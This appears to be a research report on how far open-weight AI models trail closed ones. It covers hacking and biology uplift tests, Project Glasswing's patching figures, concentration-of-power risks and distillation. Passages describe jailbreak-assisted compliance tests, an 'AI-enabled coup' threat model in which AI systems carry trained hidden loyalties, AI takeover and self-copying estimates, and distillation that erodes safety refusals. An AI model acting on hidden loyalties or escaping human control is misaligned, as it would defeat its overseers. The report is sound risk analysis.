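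For example, researchers might find that the share of flaws that criminals exploited within a month rose from 10% to 16% in the first group and from 8% to 10% in the second. If the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the release, the release added about four percentage points to the first group's share. The researchers would have to test the models on each flaw under the same conditions, and use many more flaws than the 41 in ExploitBench.

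They would also need to measure repairs. If criminals attack 10% of organisations through some flaw and half of those targets have not fixed it, 5% of organisations suffer a break-in. If attacks rise to 14% but only 30% of targets have not fixed the flaw, break-ins fall to 4.2%. The release could therefore make people safer even if it made attacks more common. None of the tests of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 measured this balance between attacks and repairs.

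### Why biology is harder to test

It would be unsafe to test whether a model helps beginners make a biological weapon by letting them try, so testers use proxies such as exam questions, harmless laboratory tasks and records of which requests a model refuses. A model is dangerous in this way only if it answers the question, the answer is right, and the person can carry it out. Most tests cover only one of these conditions.

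CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a set of sensitive biological questions, recording how often it fully complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, with and without a jailbreak. But it answered fewer of the questions than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer could count as full compliance.

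General science tests give some idea of the second condition. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, a difference smaller than the margin of error. GLM-5.2 was further behind on olympiad problems from the FrontierScience benchmark, with 74.5% against 83.0%. These results suggest that GLM-5.2's general scientific knowledge is close to that of a leading closed model, even though its hacking skills were far behind. They do not show that it knows the specialised facts a weapon would require, or that it can explain why an experiment has gone wrong.

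Testing the third condition requires trials with people. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to work with the internet alone or with a model as well, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that calls for similar laboratory skills. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able participants all end up in one group. The trial would have to be large, because few beginners may succeed either way. If a model doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial with 75 people in each group would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold.

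A finding of no benefit also becomes outdated as models improve. The two comparisons from early 2024 that found no significant advantage over the internet tested much weaker models, and they measured access to information, not success in a laboratory. We can infer little from them about GLM-5.2 or its successors. A finding of benefit would apply better to newer models, because a stronger model would probably help at least as much if it was equally willing to answer.

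CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 may partly apply to GLM-5.3, because the two share a base model and so probably learned much the same biology in pretraining. But the later training that more than doubled GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score could also have changed how well it applies that knowledge, or which questions it refuses. Kimi K3 comes from a different developer and would need its own tests.

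## How long is the closed companies' lead, and does it protect or endanger the public?

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. On a broad index of ability, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports this lag of 64 days and also a lag of 93 days. The second figure is larger because it runs to 3 December, the day Raschka made the comparison, and not because either model had changed.

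Other choices matter more. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, estimates of the lag run from two months to eight.

### How testers measure a lag

Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and looks for the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. This requires a score that stays comparable over the years, so testers have to combine many benchmarks into one number.

CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro using item response theory, a method from school exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all its results, then checked when American models had reached the same ability as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

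On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

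In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, the model matched closed models that were only two months old. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. UK AISI tested the same model only on hacking.

| Basis of the estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
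|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's judgement in its paper | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI's simulated company network | over 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of this spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, and matched or beat it on three mathematics contests. But it was 16 points behind on CAISI's private programming benchmark and 17 points behind on a set of abstract puzzles that outsiders have hardly seen. Memorised answers to public tests may account for part of the difference. CAISI has a national interest in the result, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the scores, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well.

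Testers also compare different groups. CAISI compared American models with Chinese ones, while Raschka compared closed models with open-weight ones. He found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days in December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into it. Japan's institute found that a change of settings multiplied GLM-5.3's score by almost 14. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

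Even careful measurements of the lead rely on imprecise scores. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, calculated the average lag since January on Epoch AI's general index. On that index, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Averaging over several models reduces the error, but a claim that one release has narrowed the gap by a month or two deserves little trust.

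Outsiders can't tell when a company built a model it hasn't announced. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and his method also leaves out models like Mythos Preview that only selected organisations could use. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume they don't (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

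### The lag in hacking

UK AISI based its July estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. In the first, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight called for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it. In the second test, the 32-step attack on a simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

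UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has few such networks. A model may get stuck on a network because it can't carry out the next step of the attack, or because it loses track of a long job.

Measuring the lag in months leaves out differences in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's.

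UK AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that it scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives late January to late February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from the paper's publication gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes the announcement. CAISI and Anthropic's exploit tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview 143 days after Anthropic announced it.

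UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, using three new simulated networks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. It did about as well as a closed model from June, and the testers concluded that the gap had broadly held. However, the level of hacking ability that anyone could download had risen.

### Has a six-month margin gone?

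The House committees stated in their November report that a six-month margin no longer holds. The estimates only partly support this claim. Epoch AI's estimates include the dated findings in its *Open-weight models*.

| Published | Tester | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General, China behind the US | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
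| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | about 3 months |

Epoch AI and Raschka estimate that open models lag closed ones by well under six months in general ability. But Epoch AI's estimate was already about three months in October 2025, so by that measure the margin did not disappear in 2026. On hacking, UK AISI did find that the lag had shrunk, to a range that includes six months, while Lee and Barry's estimate from October contradicts the committees. Six months is a reasonable planning assumption for hacking ability, with a real chance that the next open model arrives sooner.

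People with a stake in the debate also choose figures from the range that independent testers have found across different abilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said in June that the United States led China by six to nine months. Mozilla, which supports open technology, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

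### What defenders did with the time

UK AISI and Anthropic argue that a lead gives defenders time to prepare. For that to work, defenders need access to the stronger model while attackers lack it. They must use it to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto people's machines before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

Mythos Preview is the best test so far. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Members also received up to $100 million in usage credits (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The project had about 50 partners by late May. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

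The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Separately, Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code much of the internet relies on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the progress of that scan by 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
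| Confirmed as that serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% had been patched. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for repairs had only just begun, and that it had probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

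Anthropic's count dates from 98 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August, so it doesn't show how many of these flaws had patches by then. The 90-day period for the 530 ran out by 20 August, so many of them may have been fixed just in time. The flaws nobody had reported yet are a bigger problem. If Anthropic sent all 530 reports after 7 April, it averaged about 12 a day, and at that pace it would have sent about 1,700 by 28 August. It expected the flaws already found to include nearly 3,900 serious ones, so more than half of those would still have been unreported.

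The partners may have fixed a much larger share of the flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they could change their own code without asking anyone. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws were fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patches among 1,596 reports of every severity, a repair rate of 6%. It describes those reports as part of the 10,000, but they come from the open-source scan, so the rate can't be applied to the partners.

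The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Some secrecy about unrepaired flaws is sensible, but it means the 10,000 figure is still only Anthropic's own count of what its product achieved. The report that only 75 of 530 flaws had patches is easier to believe, because Anthropic had little to gain by publishing it.

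A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Once an open-weight model can do this, every published fix gives attackers a chance to target users who have yet to update. Hospitals and small businesses update slowly, so they gain least from the closed companies' five-month lead.

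### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

In October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that there was little public sign of harm more than a month after its release. After a rush of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes ahead.

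The calm after GLM-5.3's release is also what one would expect if the lead had protected the public. By then the largest software companies had spent almost five months repairing flaws, time they would not have had if the weights had come out in April. The October vulnerabilities do not settle the question the other way, because finding many of them led to fixes, and closed models could have found them too.

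Saxe objects instead that the restrictions on Mythos kept the best model from many defenders, even though its developer could have monitored for misuse around the clock. Meanwhile, attackers could run GLM-5.2 without any monitoring. He would rather give wide access to defenders and the companies that build their tools, even if some attackers got it too. If he is right, the length of the lead matters less than how many defenders can use the best model. Anthropic's decision to admit about 150 more organisations suggests that the first group was too small, though Anthropic lacked the safeguards it thought a general release required.

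### AISLE's challenge

AISLE, a European company that sells AI systems for finding software flaws, disputed that Mythos Preview had much of a lead. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had used to show off the model and gave the relevant code to small, cheap open-weight models (Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). *Small models also found the vulnerabilities*, an online post, reports that all eight models he tried detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around a model and the expertise built into that system.

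The reply was that AISLE had made the task much easier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that AISLE gave the small models the relevant part of the code, a description of what to look for and hints about the type of flaw, whereas Mythos Preview had searched whole programs.

AISLE responded with a further test. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple program, nano-analyzer, that scans an entire codebase without being given the flaw's location. It detected the same FreeBSD flaw repeatedly, even with the small model, and found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These results answer much of the objection, but a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. If five of a program's 10,000 functions had serious flaws, a tool that flagged all five and 5% of the sound functions would give its user about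 500 false alarms to check.

Fort's later comparisons use public records that anyone can check. In OpenSSL's April release, maintainers credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with one. In the widely used program curl, only one of the five issues that Mythos reported was a real vulnerability, and it was minor (Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*). But the records don't show how much time and money each company spent, and Fort chose which software to compare. The share of real flaws in curl was also much lower than in Anthropic's scan, where checkers found that about 91% of the serious flaws they examined were real.

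AISLE's evidence is about finding flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that the challenge was to Mythos Preview's exclusivity, not its overall performance. The lead in building complete attacks was real, since even Kimi K3 had built none on ExploitBench in July. Before GLM-5.3, attackers probably had useful help finding flaws but much less help exploiting them.

### How a lead could become a danger

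The same head start can protect software users and give the leading company power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. People who attempt a coup today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that do the same work could obey a single leader, or their builders could train a hidden loyalty into them. A group with sole access to the best models could also plan and hack better than anyone who tried to stop it.

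No one has seized power in this way, so the argument depends on what future models could do. It also requires three things at once: a capable model, a group willing to misuse it, and colleagues, courts and rival companies who notice too late. A long lead makes the third more likely.

When AI progresses faster, a lead of the same length means a larger gap in capability. On CAISI's scale, the best American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, an eight-month lead would amount to 920 points and multiply the odds by about 156. A lead that looks tolerable now could therefore become dangerous even if it stayed the same length.

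Such a gap is hard for outsiders to see when companies use their models only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warned that companies could use their most capable models internally, especially for AI research, while outsiders knew little about them. The public might learn of a mistake or an abuse there only much later. Toner's complaint about secrecy concerns the same problem. When a company sells a model, customers and independent testers can at least find out what it can do.

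Governments can also cut off access to a closed model, as the June order against Anthropic showed. Fort used the episode to advertise AISLE's system, which runs on widely available models, but the weakness he pointed out is real. A defender in another country who had built a security system around Mythos would have lost access to the model overnight, through no fault of their own.

These dangers do not prove that companies should publish their weights. Governments could require companies to tell outside inspectors about their internal models, or split access among several bodies so that no one group has it alone. Publication also would not remove the lead, because whoever wanted to abuse a new model could do so during the months before an open-weight model caught up. Open weights mainly limit how long one group can have an ability that no one else has, and for the largest models that benefit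 goes to people who can afford the hardware.

Some of those who warn about concentration also stand to gain from the warning. Z.ai and Moonshot AI gain customers when people fear depending on Anthropic or OpenAI. A chip seller that warns of concentration would profit if thousands of organisations each bought hardware to run their own models. China's government would like an American lead to look illegitimate. On the other side, Anthropic benefits from the lead because it makes the models Anthropic sells scarcer, and the story that its restricted model helps protect the internet is good for its business. But Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting Mythos Preview, which is better evidence of its sincerity than its warning is.

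### Open weights as a check on closed companies

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that openness strengthens defence and says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company makes its money from open models and used one when it was hacked. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

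The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more unusual case for open weights, because he accepts that they could kill many people. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing their weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic. Covid killed around 30 million people by his figure, so an added 0.1% chance each year of a pandemic as deadly would cause an average of 30,000 deaths a year. His estimate of 100,000 requires a somewhat higher chance or worse pandemics, and he calls it very uncertain.

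Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits probably outweighed this harm. With the weights, researchers outside the companies can retrain a model however they like, study it without its refusals and examine its internal workings. The public can also see what AI can do when models are published, which he thinks would reduce the risks of a coup and of AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects about 20% of people to die from that and other AI-related causes.

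A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, so publication would save more lives than it took in a year if it reduced that toll by just one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small. Publication could also increase the risk by as much, since outside researchers would use the weights to make AI more capable, as Greenblatt acknowledges. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether open weights help safety research more than they speed up other AI research. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has much less reason to accept the deaths publication would cause.

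The case also assumes that closed companies give outside researchers poor access. Greenblatt says the benefits of publishing model weights would be substantially lower if these companies let vetted researchers retrain and examine their models. The case would also be weaker if governments and companies were competent. He does not campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

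Greenblatt was writing soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. By April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, against 143.4 for Opus 4. General ability is not the same as skill in biology, but we can no longer safely assume that open-weight models are below the level he had in mind. He also supports publication only up to a point. He expects it to become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help, and perhaps once they can significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

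## What does distillation copy, and how much does it help?

Developers of open-weight models can catch up with a closed model partly by training on its answers. How much this helps depends on how much of the model's output they can see. A company that distils its own model sees the probability the model gives to every possible next word, while an outsider usually gets only the finished text.

### Learning from probabilities

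Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what a large, slow network (the teacher) had learned to a small one (the student) that needed less computation to run. An image-recognition network gives a probability to every label, including the wrong ones. It might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far tinier chance of being a carrot. The student can learn from the teacher's probabilities which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

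A language model works the same way with words. It computes a score z for each possible next word and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the unlikely words count for more in training. The student computes its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and training changes its weights to reduce this loss:

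L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. It matters when the student also trains on the correct answers, which Hinton and colleagues recommended, with a lower weight on that part of the loss.

Suppose the sentence so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a score of 6, "rug" 3 and "moon" 0. The student gives the same words 3, 3 and 0.

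| Word | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 95.0% | 66.5% | 42.2% |
| rug | 4.7% | 24.5% | 42.2% |
| moon | 0.2% | 9.0% | 15.5% |

Without the factor T², the student's loss is 0.95, and the lowest possible loss is 0.83. Training raises the student's score for "mat" and lowers its other two scores.

In a test on handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors. The same network made 74 when trained by distillation from a much larger teacher, which made 67. The researchers also trained a student without showing it any 3s. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

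### Learning from text alone

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when the student's developer has only text, the target in the formula becomes 100% for the word the teacher wrote and 0% for every other word. The loss is then −ln q for that word, which is ordinary fine-tuning. A student that sees "mat" doesn't learn that "rug" is a better guess than "moon". The training step even lowers "rug" more than "moon", because the student had rated "rug" higher. Asking the teacher the same question thousands of times would reveal the missing probabilities, but it would be very expensive.

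Outsiders can use a teacher's text in several ways. The simplest is to collect answers and fine-tune the student on them. They can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward high grades. Or they can have the teacher write practice tasks for the student to solve by trial and error. Anthropic says it found all three uses in the traffic it traced to Chinese developers.

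Collected answers show the student how the teacher works, but the student makes different mistakes and ends up in situations the teacher never faced. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's own attempts and explains in words what to correct. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) keeps the teacher's guidance close to the way the student already writes.

Text-only teaching of this kind can work well. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), two student models queried a teacher model during training and were then tested without it. The student with 4 billion parameters gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 5.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. The student with 9 billion gained 9.9 and 4.4 points. On another benchmark, a student that queried the teacher but was trained without the distillation step scored 12.3 points lower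 than one trained with both.

### What stays with the teacher

None of these methods gives the student the teacher's weights or architecture. When DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1 to train much smaller models designed by Alibaba and Meta, the smaller models kept their own architectures.

The smaller models also kept most of what they had learned in pretraining. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. It taught the smaller models with examples totaling about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% as many. A student model can't learn facts from the examples if they don't contain them, so a developer still needs a good base model of its own.

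Some copying happens without the developer querying the teacher model. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately pretrain its base model on AI-written text, but found that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those answers.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested what many people then believed, that models cheaply trained to imitate ChatGPT were nearly as good as it was. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs, and crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

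Factual tests gave a different result. On a set of trivia questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before training and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The model had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and habit of writing lists, and the raters had mistaken these for knowledge. After narrower training, on about 6,000 trivia questions and answers written by ChatGPT, the model scored 27%.

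By 2025 base models were stronger, and developers could copy reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A student that imitates this working learns a method as well as a style. DeepSeek had R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct solutions. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on other subjects. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used just 1,000 examples of reasoning from Google's Gemini, and training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

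Both groups trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. AIME and MATH-500 test competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat version | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
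| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 itself, for comparison | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

The comparison is rough because AIME has only 30 problems, and the Gemini-trained student started from the chat version while the R1-trained student started from the raw base model. Still, training on R1's examples closed about 86% of the gap between the chat version and R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA Diamond. This is consistent with distillation passing on ways of working more easily than scientific knowledge.

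The smaller experiment also suggests that the student was learning to use abilities it already had. The student improved greatly even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of Gemini's 1,000 solutions correct. Training on all 59,000 examples the researchers had collected added little, while training on 1,000 random examples worked much worse than training on the 1,000 they chose for difficulty, variety and quality.

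A weak student model learns less from the same teacher. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini scored 52% to 55% on school-level word problems, compared with 3% after training on only the questions and final answers. On harder competition problems, the teachers' reasoning raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full version, but it still helped, so a company that shows customers only summaries makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it.

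### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in its February accusations. If each had 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which is about 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set but more than seven times the 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models. The number of exchanges is also larger than any of the public sets of reasoning examples that *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes, which range from 1,000 to 3.2 million examples.

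The total is misleading, however, because no single company had all 16 million exchanges. The exchanges may also have been much longer. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for programming sessions.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
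| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 130 to 325 billion |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model, but he thought the amounts for the other two companies could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens. The table includes only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and the companies may also have used other American models.

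Even an exact count would not show how much a developer benefited. The developer may throw away most of what it collects, and a long programming session may send the same code back and forth many times. Lambert adds that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

A small amount of teacher text can also help a student more than its size suggests. Suppose a teacher writes 50,000 practice tasks of 500 tokens each, or 25 million tokens. If the student attempts each task 16 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 8 billion tokens of practice. Counting only the teacher's tokens would leave out nearly all of this training.

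The benefit also depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If another model could have written equally good examples, losing access to Claude would make little difference. Lambert thought Claude was unusually valuable for teaching models to carry out long tasks with tools, but expected that advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

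Anthropic says that the rapid advances of these companies "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* goes further and calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI, citing Chinese academic and industry papers. These papers, like Anthropic's records, are good evidence that developers distil, but not of how much distillation improved their models.

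Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It guesses that distillation could let a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. For example, if distillation cut the computing needed to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

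The guess rests partly on DeepSeek's small students, which on some tests matched models that had needed far more pretraining. It also draws on Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. But Olmo 3's developers also used other training methods, so distillation alone may save less. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. Epoch AI also assumes that DeepSeek's students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes only fine-tuning on text. If DeepSeek's account is right, the result applies better to outsiders.

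*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is oversold. In this account, a teacher's examples give a model a start on problems it can't yet solve, and most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Without American models, Chinese companies could hire experts to write examples, as American companies do, but this would be slower and cost much more. The essay's author works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, and so has a reason to play down the practice.

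Outsiders can check part of the argument because DeepSeek published its method. Reinforcement learning, without examples from a teacher model, raised its R1-Zero model's score on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model may already have been trained on OpenAI's answers from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the small model scored 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's chat version. So a model can learn to reason without copying another model's reasoning, but copying may still save a developer time and money.

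To measure properly how much distillation contributes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with outputs from American models and once with the best substitute it could get. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model. So although there is good evidence that distillation helps, the claim that Chinese progress depends on it is not well supported.

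### Do the teacher's safeguards carry over?

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is certainly true of filters, monitoring and bans, which are part of the service and not the model. Filters can greatly reduce unsafe answers. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the company's filtering system and 8.5% of the time with it.

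Distillation can copy refusals because they appear in the teacher's answers. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, which included polite refusals. A student can learn to refuse in this way only if its training data includes examples. A developer who asks Claude for thousands of programming solutions will get few refusals, and can delete those before training.

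Copying refusals doesn't always work either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after training on about 28,000 refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. About a third of these were borderline answers that gave careful, partial help. The researchers suspect that the student models copied the wording without the judgement behind it.

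Distillation can also damage safeguards the student already has. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students complied with more harmful requests after distillation on harmless tasks. The effect varies by behaviour. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models gave toxic answers to ordinary prompts 20.3% of the time, compared with 17.7% for standard chat models. Their rate of stereotyped answers was also higher, at 10.5% compared with 4.9%, but they protected private information better.

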